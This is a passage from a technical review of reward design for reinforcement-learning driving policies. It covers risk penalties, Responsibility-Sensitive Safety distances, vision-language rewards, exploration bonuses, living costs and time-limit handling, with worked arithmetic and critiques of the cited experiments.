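The risk penalty depends on two conditions. The car is safe from another vehicle if it can still stop before the area where their paths cross, or if it can clear that area before the other vehicle arrives. Each condition gets a score from −1 to 0, and the higher one becomes the risk score for that vehicle, because meeting either condition is enough. The total reward is 0.8 times the risk score of the most dangerous vehicle plus 0.2 times the car's speed divided by 5 m/s.

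Suppose the car is too close to stop but would clear the crossing 1.5 s before the other vehicle could reach it. The risk score is −0.27. At full speed, the total reward is −0.21 + 0.20, or about −0.01, which is roughly the same as the reward for waiting at the line. With a 2-second margin, crossing would have a higher reward than waiting.

The penalty as printed covers only vehicles, and the imaginary cars appear only in the observations. The policy therefore has to learn that a blind corner is dangerous by incurring the penalty when vehicles come out from behind the obstacle and the car can neither stop nor get clear.

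Kamran and colleagues compared this policy with two others in CARLA. One used the same network with a collision-only reward, which gave −2 for a crash, +1 for getting across and a tiny penalty for time. The other was a rule-based policy that chose the highest speed that would still be safe two seconds later in the worst case, treating the imaginary cars as real.

Both learned policies reached high success rates within 400,000 training steps, but the collision-only policy was less stable. It also tended to approach blind intersections fast and brake suddenly, and it chose the slow speed less than a fifth as often as the rule-based policy did. The risk-aware policy chose the slow speed slightly more often than the rule-based policy and crept forward until it could see.

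The test scenarios were harder than the training ones, with denser traffic, worse obstructions, noisy speed measurements or a shorter sensor range. When the range was cut from the 70 m used in training to 40 m, the risk-aware policy succeeded every time and the collision-only policy 90% of the time. The rule-based policy stayed safe by assuming the worst case, but it never moved, because a fast car could always have been just out of sight. The risk-aware policy was instead trained with a reward for speed, which offset part of the risk penalty.

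The experiment does not show that this measure caused the gain. The risk-aware policy received feedback at every step and a reward for speed, while the collision-only policy received almost no feedback until the end of an episode. Some of the difference may come from more frequent feedback of any kind. Kamran and colleagues also report no repeat training runs, so the gap of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

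### Measures learned from images and text

A formula based on positions and speeds gives the same risk for a pedestrian waiting on the pavement as for one about to step into the road, if both are standing still at the same distance. Some researchers therefore use vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, to judge how dangerous a scene looks.

Most of these methods use CLIP, a model that turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption come out similar. LORD, by Ye and colleagues, penalises the car when the scene resembles a description of something undesirable. VLM-RL compares the scene with two descriptions, one good and one bad:

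$$R = 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{good}) - 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{bad})$$

The good description is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and the bad one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road", which describes a crash that has already happened. Just before a crash, the road is still clear and no cars have collided, so there is no obvious reason why a near miss should score badly.

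Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), who also developed VLM-RL, tried to fix this in *DriveVLM-RL*. They keep the comparison above, applying it to an overhead view, and add a second system in which a larger model examines the latest front-camera frames. A small object detector first checks whether a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal is in view. If so, the larger model writes a description of the danger, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", and CLIP measures how well the image fits it. These models take half a second to two seconds per answer, which is too slow for driving, so Huang and colleagues use them only to compute rewards during training.

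The combined score sets a target speed. If the score is 0.02, the system rescales it to 0.4, and the car gets the most reward for driving at 40% of its top speed. At −0.02 the target is 27%. The system then multiplies the reward for matching the target by factors for lane position, heading and stability. Danger therefore lowers the target speed instead of subtracting a term from the reward.

Huang and colleagues trained DriveVLM-RL and eleven alternatives in one CARLA town with 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. On ten new routes in the same town, DriveVLM-RL completed 57%, compared with 40% for VLM-RL and 50% for the best hand-written reward. It collided more often than VLM-RL (0.20 times per drive against 0.10), but its collisions happened at an average of 1.8 km/h, compared with 10.1 km/h for VLM-RL. LORD's reward only describes what to avoid, which gives a car little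 incentive to set off, and its car completed no routes and moved about 4 metres per drive.

Their boldest claim is that the policy learns to drive safely even with the collision penalty set to zero. They retrained three systems this way, including ChatScene, whose hand-written reward favours smooth driving:

| Result with no collision penalty | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
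| Training episodes with a vehicle collision | 23% | 17% | 81% |
| Training episodes that hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 27% | 34% | 33% |
| Distance per training episode | 865 m | 1,024 m | 1,390 m |
| Test routes completed | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| Collisions per test drive | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Impact speed in tests | 0.7 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 3.9 km/h |

Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode. Since the remaining rewards are never negative, the loss of later rewards acted as an implicit collision penalty. Only crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists carried no penalty, because they neither reduced the reward nor ended the episode. DriveVLM-RL did best at avoiding these crashes, but it still hit someone in more than a quarter of its latest training episodes.

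Part of that lead comes from driving less. The share of episodes with such a crash, divided by the distance driven, is roughly 0.32 per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL, 0.33 for VLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene. The total number of these crashes during training also varied widely between DriveVLM-RL's three runs, with a mean of 476 and a standard deviation of 176. The means for VLM-RL and ChatScene were 608 and 556. The low impact speed is the better result because it suggests that the car was already braking, although it also varied a lot between runs.

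Learned measures can also misjudge risk. When Huang and colleagues had the larger model describe every frame, it produced warnings about vehicles that might suddenly appear on an empty road, and the completion rate fell from 57% to 30% in a single run. The detector prevents many such false alarms, but cars and vans do not trigger it. In the example of the parked van and the oncoming car, the larger model would stay switched off unless a person, a two-wheeler or an animal was also in view. The only visual measure of danger would then be the overhead picture's resemblance to a crash.

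The measure also did not make the policy reliable in towns where it had not been trained. Across four such towns, DriveVLM-RL had the least severe collisions but completed only 6% of routes on average, compared with 7% for VLM-RL and 14% for ChatScene.

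## Building the penalty: an example from intersections

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety reward based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for intersections without traffic lights. Abouelazm and colleagues had suggested this basis for safety rewards a year earlier. The paper gives nearly every formula and parameter, so a reader can follow the penalty from its definition to its effect on crashes.

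Abouelazm and colleagues start from a known failure in which a stationary obstacle blocks the car's lane. A human driver would wait until the obstacle was gone. A policy that loses points for every step without progress may do better by driving into it, because the crash ends the episode and stops the losses. The researchers accept that changing the weights may help, but they think the underlying fault is a safety term that gives no signal until impact.

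### Turning a ranking into weights

Their reward borrows its structure from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019). A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, each with a score for how badly a drive violates it. One rule, for example, measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so slowing down still improves the score when a car can no longer avoid hitting someone. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less. This means that no number of small violations of lower-priority rules can outweigh a violation of a higher-priority one. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying out of the oncoming lane, the car crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle.

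Most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a single number, so Abouelazm and colleagues convert each rank into a weight. Level *i* of the ranking gets the weight

$$w_i = \beta^{\,i-1}, \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

| Level | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| End of episode | Reaching the goal, colliding, leaving the road | 50 |
| Traffic rules | Speeding, running a red light | 1 |
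| Progress | Distance along the route | 1 |
| Risk | Danger from the most dangerous road user or obstacle | 1 |
| Driving style | Distance from the lane centre and from a desired speed of 4 m/s | 0.25 |
| Comfort | Acceleration, steering rate, jerk | 0.0625 |

They scale the terms to a common range of about 0 to 1 before weighting them. The two lowest levels can then subtract at most about 0.31 points per step, less than a complete loss of progress would. With more levels, the weights below the top would add up to at most β/(1 − β), which is below 1 if β is below one half.

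This only approximates a ranking, because a small gain at one level can still offset a small loss at another. Driving half a lane width off centre lowers the reward by 0.0625 points per step, and the car can recover that by going 0.4 m/s faster. Risk and progress have equal weights, so a gain in the progress term offsets an equal loss in the risk term. Rulebooks for driving often put progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues ranked it higher because a car that gets little reward for progress may learn never to set off.

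The 2025 reward takes its weighting method from *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024), but its weights don't change with the situation as they do in the 2024 paper. In that paper, every rule has a coefficient of 1 on an open road. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the coefficients for staying in the lane and on the road fall to 0.1, while the coefficient for avoiding collisions stays at 1. A car stuck behind the parked van could therefore pull out for a tenth of the usual penalty.

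### The price of crashing and of waiting

When an episode ends in a crash, the car receives only the collision penalty for that step:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -50\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

The top speed v_max is 6 m/s. The penalty for a crash is 50 points at top speed, 37.5 at 3 m/s, and about 29 at walking pace (1 m/s). Speed matters much less here than in Cai and Hsu's penalty, which is 73 times as large at 6 m/s as at a standstill. The penalty for leaving the road is always 50 points, more than for any crash below top speed. The car earns 50 points for reaching the goal, or 25 if it finishes too far from the lane centre.

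Running out of time carries no penalty, because Abouelazm and colleagues did not want to discourage the car from waiting for others to pass. But the desired-speed term still discourages waiting. A stationary car misses the desired speed by 100%, so it loses 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 points per step. Without discounting, a car that waits for 200 steps loses 25 points, as many as in the gentlest possible crash. The failure that motivated the design is therefore still possible in principle if episodes are long enough.

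### The safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A year earlier, the same researchers had argued that maximising expected reward cannot ensure safety. RSS defines how a car must drive so that it never causes a crash. It cannot rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The first two of its five rules are not to hit anyone from behind and not to cut in recklessly.

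For one car following another, RSS uses a more cautious version of the worst-case stopping distance from the previous section. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole reaction time ρ, then brakes at only a modest rate:

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Abouelazm and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 s, the rear car's acceleration *a* to 6 m/s², its braking *b* to 4 m/s² and the front car's braking *b*_f to 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 6 m/s, the rear car covers 2.07 m before it reacts and 7.61 m while braking, and the front car takes 2.25 m to stop:

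$$2.07 + 7.61 - 2.25 \approx 7.4 \text{ m}$$

When the obstacle ahead is stationary, the last term becomes zero and the gap grows to 9.7 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace negative results with zero, since a slow car behind a fast one needs no minimum gap. The 2025 version, as printed, omits this step, so a designer copying it should add it back.

The 7.4 m figure is cautious because it is calculated with the rear car reaching 7.8 m/s before braking, above its top speed of 6 m/s. If the car stayed at 6 m/s, it would need only about 4 m. At 25 m/s the same parameters would require a gap of 58 m, mainly because the rear car is assumed to brake half as hard as the front one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a car that assumes others can brake arbitrarily hard has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic stops flowing.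 They want regulators to set the parameter values.

RSS comes with a proof that a rear car that responds as required whenever the gap becomes too short never hits the front car, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of the same property for driving in one direction, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof relies on the car being obliged to brake. A reward function only penalises following too closely, so a policy may still do it if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Using the RSS distance in a penalty therefore does not preserve the guarantee.

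### The ellipse-shaped risk field

To turn distances into penalties, Abouelazm and colleagues use an ellipse-shaped risk field. It takes the gap g_x between the two vehicles along the road and the gap g_y across it, and compares each with a desired clearance, r_x or r_y:

$$P_{\text{risk}} = \left[\left(\frac{g_x}{r_x}\right)^{p_x} + \left(\frac{g_y}{r_y}\right)^{p_y} + 1\right]^{-4}$$

When the vehicles touch, both gaps are zero and the penalty is 1. A large gap in either direction makes the bracket large and the penalty tiny. This matches RSS, in which a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways.

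The reward includes two versions of the field, each with a weight of 0.5. The geometric version uses fixed clearances of 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it. The dynamic version uses the RSS distances, which change with speed. For two cars following each other at 6 m/s, r_x is 7.4 m and p_x is 4. The dynamic penalty is 0.06 at the full safe distance, 0.33 at three-quarters of it and 0.78 at half.

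A car following at 6 m/s earns about 0.94 points per step before the risk terms. With a gap of 3 m, the two risk terms together subtract 0.45 points, almost all of it from the dynamic term. With a gap of 7.4 m, they subtract 0.03. The car can therefore raise its reward by dropping back and then matching the front car's speed.

The elongated shape also avoids some of the false alarms of a circular field. Under Liu's circular formula, passing a parked car at 1 m scored worst of the four scenes in the previous section. Here the penalty for it is almost zero, rising to about 0.3 points per step at 30 cm.

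The field is weaker for oncoming traffic. If the car pulls out around the van and meets an oncoming car, both at 6 m/s, the safe distance is the sum of two stopping distances, or 19.4 m. But for oncoming vehicles, Abouelazm and colleagues lower p_x to 2 and emphasise sideways clearance more. With 10 m left between the two cars, less than a second before impact, the risk terms subtract only about 0.19 points. By then the policy depends mainly on what it has learned from the collision penalty.

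The formula also needs a correction that is missing from the paper. Abouelazm and colleagues calculate each gap by subtracting the vehicles' average length or width from the distance between their centres. For two cars in the same lane, each 2 m wide, the sideways gap is −2 m. Raising it to an even power makes it positive, so the formula treats the overlap as clearance, and the geometric penalty is about 0.00001 even when the bumpers touch. Setting negative gaps to zero fixes this. The program may well do so already, since the trained car did learn to avoid some collisions, but a designer who copied the printed formula would get almost no penalty for approaching a car directly ahead. The figures above assume the correction.

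### Crossing traffic

At an intersection, the most important danger often comes from the side. For crossing vehicles, Abouelazm and colleagues replace the dynamic ellipse with time to collision (TTC), calculated in two dimensions. The method comes from Hou, List and Guo (2014), in *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models*. It draws a circle around each vehicle and solves for the time *t* at which the circles touch:

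$$\lVert \Delta p + t\,\Delta v \rVert = R_1 + R_2$$

Here Δp and Δv are the relative position and velocity, and R₁ and R₂ are the radii. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, approach a crossing at right angles at 6 m/s, and both are 24.5 m from the point where their paths meet. Their circles have a radius of about 2.5 m and touch after 3.5 s.

Hou and colleagues value circles because they are fast to calculate with, but warn that they fit a car's shape badly. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes would already have overlapping circles, so the method suits crossing traffic better than parallel traffic. Including acceleration makes the equation fourth-degree. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a worst case in which both cars accelerate towards each other, but their printed equation contains only positions and velocities.

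The TTC then goes through a logarithm:

$$P_{\text{TTC}} = -\log_{10}\left[\max\left(0.1,\ \min\left(\frac{\text{TTC}}{7\text{ s}},\ 1\right)\right)\right]$$

They do not state the logarithm's base, but they give the range as 0 to 1, which implies base 10. (A natural logarithm would reach 2.3.) At 3.5 s the penalty is −log₁₀(0.5), or about 0.30. Each further halving of the time adds 0.30, until the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 s. Unlike 1/TTC, the penalty starts from zero at its threshold and has an upper limit.

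With the weight of 0.5 applied, one step with a TTC of 1.4 s reduces the reward by 0.35 points, while one step of waiting at the line reduces it by 0.125. Letting a close car pass therefore gives a higher reward than crossing in front of it, as long as the wait is not much longer than the risky part of the crossing would have been.

RSS has its own method for junctions, based on right of way. A car with priority may keep going as long as the other car can still stop. The TTC penalty ignores priority, so a car on the main road loses as many points as the one that should give way to it. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, Dong and Guo (2025) replace the hand-written formula with a network trained to predict long-term collision risk, and feed its prediction into the reward.

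### The experiment

Abouelazm and colleagues trained a DQN in CARLA. The network takes in a front camera image, a laser scan, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the car's speed and acceleration. It chooses a target speed and a sideways offset from the lane centre, and a conventional planner turns these into a trajectory. They trained the policy at three T-junctions and four four-way intersections, with randomly placed vehicles and obstacles. They then tested it at one T-junction and two four-way intersections that it had never encountered.

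The study compares three rewards. The first covers traffic rules and progress, the second adds driving style and comfort, and the third adds risk. All three include the rewards and penalties for ending an episode. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Share of test drives | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, density 0.5 | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
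| Collision, density 0.75 | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| Collision, density 1.0 | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road, density 0.5 | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Left the road, density 0.75 | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Left the road, density 1.0 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Success, density 1.0 | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The second reward's safe-state terms rewarded the car for staying near the lane centre at a sensible speed. At full density, they stopped it leaving the road, but it still crashed in about 62% of drives. Adding the risk term cut the collision rate to 38.8%. The car averaged 2.78 m/s, compared with 2.91 m/s without the risk term, and no drive ran out of time, so it did not avoid collisions by standing still.

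Abouelazm and colleagues report a 21% average decrease in collisions compared with baseline rewards. This figure is the average drop in percentage points compared with the second reward (15.9, 23.4 and 23.9 points at the three densities). The relative decrease was 38 to 45%, so anyone who reads the 21% as a relative figure will underestimate the effect.

The risk term brought back a failure that the lane term had removed. At full density, road departures rose from 0 to 12.8%, which offset more than half of the fall in collisions. The share of drives ending in a collision or a road departure fell by only 11 points, from 62.7% to 51.6%. Abouelazm and colleagues call the rise in departures slight and a necessary trade-off. One plausible cause, which they did not test, is that moving away from another vehicle can improve the risk term far more than it worsens the lane term, which pushes the car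 towards the edge of the road.

### What produced the improvement

The comparison supports adding a risk penalty, but it does not show that this particular design is better than others. Abouelazm and colleagues consider earlier TTC and headway penalties too simple, but they did not train a policy with either kind. They also did not test the geometric and dynamic fields separately, or the ellipse and the logarithmic TTC term separately. Because the tests took place at intersections, much of the improvement may come from the TTC term, which does not use RSS.

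Removing one part at a time from a complete system gives clearer evidence. When Liu removed the circular risk field, performance fell on several measures. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its full system had collisions in 6.0% of the last 200 training episodes in the traffic simulator SUMO, and that collisions were more frequent when either its game-theoretic reasoning or its hard safety constraint was removed. Neither test compares the RSS-based penalty with a simpler one.

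The 2025 paper gives no number of training runs or test drives, so chance is another concern. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar setup with three training runs per method. Its baseline, trained on a weighted sum that included a risk term and followed the 2025 weighting scheme, crashed in 53.8% of drives at full density, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points across runs and evaluations. The algorithm and the order of the aims had changed, so the two experiments are not exactly comparable, but that standard deviation is two-thirds of the 24-point improvement credited to the risk term in the 2025 paper.

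The 2026 paper also drops the conversion of ranks into weights. The new policy learns a separate value for each aim. Risk now ranks directly below collisions and road departures, and progress ranks below lane-keeping. The policy first discards actions that are clearly worse for safety, then compares the rest on risk, and so on down the list. Collisions at full density fell to 35.3%, and only 0.7% of drives left the road. A version that averaged the separate values crashed in 60.4% of drives, so learning them separately was not enough by itself.

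Even this method needs a hand-chosen limit on how much worse an action can be before the policy discards it. If the limit is too strict, the car may give up all progress for a tiny gain in clearance, and if it is too loose, the ranking has little effect. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the collision rate from 35.3% to 51.2%, almost as high as with the weighted sum.

None of these policies is close to usable on a road. The lowest collision rate in the 2025 experiment, at half density, was about one drive in five. Some researchers no longer rely on the reward alone at such intersections. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) adds a controller that corrects the policy's actions before the car carries them out. How strictly the controller intervenes depends on how uncertain the policy is.

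## Adding terms for exploration and time

A policy trained mainly on penalties can learn to stay parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each step of progress, 0 for standing still and −600 for a crash, without discounting. An untrained policy that crashes after 50 steps has a return of −550, while a parked car scores 0. Driving scores higher than parking only if the car averages more than 600 steps between crashes. A risk penalty of 0.3 points per step raises that threshold to 857.

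Knox and colleagues describe a conservative local optimum, in which the learner correctly learns that its current driving is too dangerous and stops driving. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers can also reward the car for exploring or penalise it for the time it takes.

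### Bonuses for new places and situations

The simplest exploration bonus divides the route into short stretches and pays for each one once per episode:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} b & \text{if the car reaches a stretch it has not visited in this episode} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Early in training, this bonus rewards the car for getting slightly further than before. It also removes the incentive to drive in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly, a problem that Knox and colleagues illustrate. But the bonus resets at the start of every episode, so it never fades and acts as a permanent progress term. It is also the same whether the car covers a stretch safely or recklessly, which is why Wu and colleagues combine their exploration term with penalties for risky driving.

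A count-based bonus does fade. A common form is

$$r_{\text{count}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s over the whole of training. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Late in training, the other reward terms therefore decide what the policy does. The difficulty is that a car almost never returns to exactly the same speed, position and traffic, so the designer has to group similar states into cells. Five quantities with 20 intervals each already make 3.2 million cells, and ten make about 10 trillion.

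Prediction-error bonuses avoid counting. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, describe one of the best known, random network distillation:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s,a) = |\phi_2(s,a) - \phi_1(s,a)|$$

One of the two networks has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the situations the car meets. The error shrinks for familiar situations and stays large for rare ones.

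Many situations that are rare for a driving policy are also dangerous. A bonus for entering the oncoming lane for the first time helps the policy learn from the penalty for being there. However, if the bonus is as large as the risk penalty, the two cancel, and a new kind of near miss carries no net penalty until it becomes familiar.

*InDRiVE* (2025) avoids this conflict by separating exploration from the driving task. The car first explores CARLA without any driving reward, seeking situations where several learned models predict different outcomes. The policy then trains for 10,000 steps on a reward for lane following or collision avoidance, with no term for novelty, while the world model and the exploration module stay frozen.

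An exploration bonus can also give little reward for changes that matter for safety. *ExploreVLA* (2026) bases its bonus on a world model's uncertainty and tests it on 1,000 scenes of straight driving. Changing the car's direction gives an average bonus of 0.29, while changing its speed gives only 0.04. The paper counts this as a success, because a car that changes speed still follows a similar path. But with a stationary queue ahead, driving slightly faster on the same path can turn a safe stop into a crash. This bonus would do little to make the policy try different speeds.

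Some terms called exploration rewards don't depend on novelty. The one in LA-RL, the highway policy by Shu and colleagues, gives a fixed reward for any lane change that keeps the car on the road. Shu and colleagues say the reward turns negative if the car changes lanes so often that it oscillates, but the printed formula has no such condition. Since the reward never decreases, the trained policy may keep making unnecessary lane changes.

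### Entropy

PPO's entropy bonus is based on how widely the policy spreads its probability over the available actions in state s:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Shu and colleagues' policy chooses between changing left, keeping its lane and changing right. If each has a probability of one third, the policy's entropy is 1.10. If the car keeps its lane with probability 0.98 and changes to each side with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. PPO multiplies the entropy by a small coefficient and adds it to the objective it maximises during training, so the reward function doesn't need an entropy term.

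The entropy term keeps the policy from settling on one action too early, but it also keeps some probability on bad actions. At one decision per second, the policy with 98% probability on lane-keeping makes an unnecessary lane change every 50 seconds on average. Designers can lower the entropy coefficient as training goes on, or have the finished policy always take its most probable action. A policy changed in this second way may drive differently from the one they trained, so they should test it in that form.

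### Living costs and the temptation to crash

A living cost charges the car for every time step:

$$r_{\text{living}} = -c$$

With c = 1 and no discounting, a route that takes 300 steps costs 100 points less than one that takes 400, so the car learns not to dawdle. The trouble starts when the car cannot make progress, as in the blocked lane that led Abouelazm and colleagues to redesign their safety term. Waiting for n steps costs

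$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

or simply cn without discounting. If a crash ends the episode and costs 600, it has a higher return than any wait that costs more than 600:

| Return from waiting, at −1 per step | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −500 | −1,000 | no lower limit |
| Discount factor 0.999 | −394 | −632 | −1,000 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | −99 | −100 | −100 |

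Without discounting, crashing immediately gives a higher return than waiting for more than 600 steps. At ten decisions a second, 600 steps is one minute, about as long as a red light. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 100, so the car waits. Raising the factor to 0.999 gives distant crashes more weight, but it also makes crashing immediately the better choice again when the wait exceeds 916 steps.

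*Reward Redesign*, a write-up of a small simulation project, reports an example of this failure. A car on a ring road lost about 0.5 points per step for errors in speed and spacing, or about 2,500 per full episode. The penalty for a crash was only 1 point, so the car learned to crash early. A discount factor of 0.99 would not have prevented this, since the discounted penalties for the remaining steps would still total about 50 points.

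The proposed remedy subtracted the car's errors from the largest possible error and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, so that the car loses future rewards if it crashes. The reasoning is sound, but the project is weak evidence that the new reward teaches a policy to avoid crashes, because the redesign also switched the simulator's own collision avoidance back on. That system had previously overridden 99% of the policy's commands.

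### Positive rewards and idling

According to the Farama Foundation documentation, highway-env keeps its rewards between 0 and 1 for the same reason, that negative rewards may encourage a policy to end an episode early by crashing. However, the reward for the parking task on the same page is never positive, so the collision penalty has to outweigh all the reward the car would lose by parking slowly.

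Making every reward positive adds a large hidden collision penalty, because a car that crashes loses the rewards it would have earned in the rest of the episode. The default highway reward is −1 for a collision and up to 0.1 for driving on the right. The Farama Foundation code rescales the sum so that a collision with no other reward scores 0 and the best possible step scores 1. If the speed reward is at most 0.4, a slow car in the left lane gets 0 before rescaling and 0.67 after. If that car crashes halfway through a 40-second episode, with one decision per second, it loses about 13 points of future reward, twenty times the rescaled collision penalty.

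The code also multiplies the reward by zero when the car leaves the road, which works only because zero is the lowest possible reward. Shu and colleagues also multiply by zero, but their rewards run from −1 to 1. A car receiving −0.4 in dense traffic could therefore raise its reward to zero by driving off the road.

Positive rewards can encourage a car to stay still. Delavari and colleagues list a small bonus for every collision-free step among the terms in use, and a parked car receives it at every step. In the earlier example, with +1 per step on the road and a discount factor of 0.99, parking safely in the lane is worth 100. Driving with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the road at each step, at a penalty of 100, is worth 82. Even perfect driving would only match the value of parking, so this reward gives the car no incentive to move.

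*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that received a bonus for staying alive. Trained without discounting and without information about the time left, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. A per-step bonus can also discourage a car from arriving. If reaching the destination ends the episode, the arrival reward has to be worth more than the 100 points the car could collect by driving around for ever. Rewarding progress along the route avoids both problems.

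### How a constant changes exploration

The highway-env page also states that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which seems to contradict its warning about negative rewards. The statement holds when episodes never end or always have the same length. A constant b adds b(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an N-step episode, so if the car can change N by crashing, the constant can change which policy is best.

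Even when the best policy stays the same, the constant affects how a learner searches for it. Sun and colleagues show that, for algorithms that learn action values, shifting the rewards has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Suppose b = −0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99. In an endless task, all true action values fall by 50, but a new network's estimates start near zero. As the car tries an action, its estimate falls towards the true value, while untried actions still look good, so the learner tries them too. A positive constant makes untried actions look worse than familiar ones.

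This also explains why a novelty bonus can fail with a DQN. The prediction-error bonus starts at about 1 everywhere, so at first it acts as a positive constant and discourages exploration. The car also receives the bonus only after it reaches a new situation, whereas optimistic estimates make an action attractive before the car tries it. Sun and colleagues tested this on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill and on four grid-navigation tasks, with ten runs each. A DQN with the usual bonus did worse than a plain DQN, but it did better than the plain DQN when 1 or 1.5 was subtracted from the bonus.

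None of these tasks involves traffic, and Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant. The effect may not carry over to PPO, which explores by sampling actions rather than picking the one with the highest estimated value. For a DQN driving policy, however, the findings conflict with the highway-env advice, because negative rewards help exploration but can also lead the policy to prefer crashing early.

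### Termination rules and time limits

A policy can learn to crash early because learning algorithms usually count everything after the end of an episode as zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes two resulting errors. Survival bias makes a policy prolong episodes when rewards are positive, and termination bias makes it end them when rewards are negative. The paper studies rewards learned from demonstrations, but the arithmetic is the same for a hand-written driving reward.

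*DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for these biases. The learner can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. A correct algorithm keeps going in the first version and ends the episode at once in the second, while a biased one does the same thing in both.

A designer can remove the hidden zero by treating the end of an episode as a state that continues to earn rewards. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives a formula for this. If the car receives the same reward r_end at every step after termination, the last step is worth

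$$r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{end}}$$

where r_last is the ordinary reward for that step. With a living cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, charging the car 1 point per step for ever after a crash adds 99 points to the cost. The car can then no longer escape the living cost by crashing. If the designer leaves out this charge when the car reaches its destination, the living cost still rewards a quick arrival.

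Simulators handle collisions differently. In MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a single reward or penalty, based on how the drive ended, replaces the usual per-step rewards on the episode's last step. In MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the episode can continue after a collision, and the agent loses 1 point for each step of contact. An agent there can't escape a per-step time penalty by crashing, but a brief, violent impact may be penalised less than a long scrape along a wall.

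Time limits need separate treatment because they are usually part of the training set-up rather than the road. If the algorithm treats a time limit as a real ending, its length can determine whether the car learns to crash. With a reward of −1 per step, no discounting and a collision penalty of 600, a blocked car maximises its return by waiting if episodes last 500 steps and by crashing if they last 1,000.

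Pardo and colleagues recommend continuing to count the value of the next state when time runs out:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

With a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the last step before the time limit is worth 1 if the algorithm treats the limit as the end of the task, and about 100 if it does not. In one experiment, a one-legged robot trained without treating the limit as an ending learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200. The same approach can help with the diagonal driving that Wu and colleagues blame on short episodes, because the value of a state near the edge of the track then includes what would happen after the time limit.

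If the task has a real deadline, the policy needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this with a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

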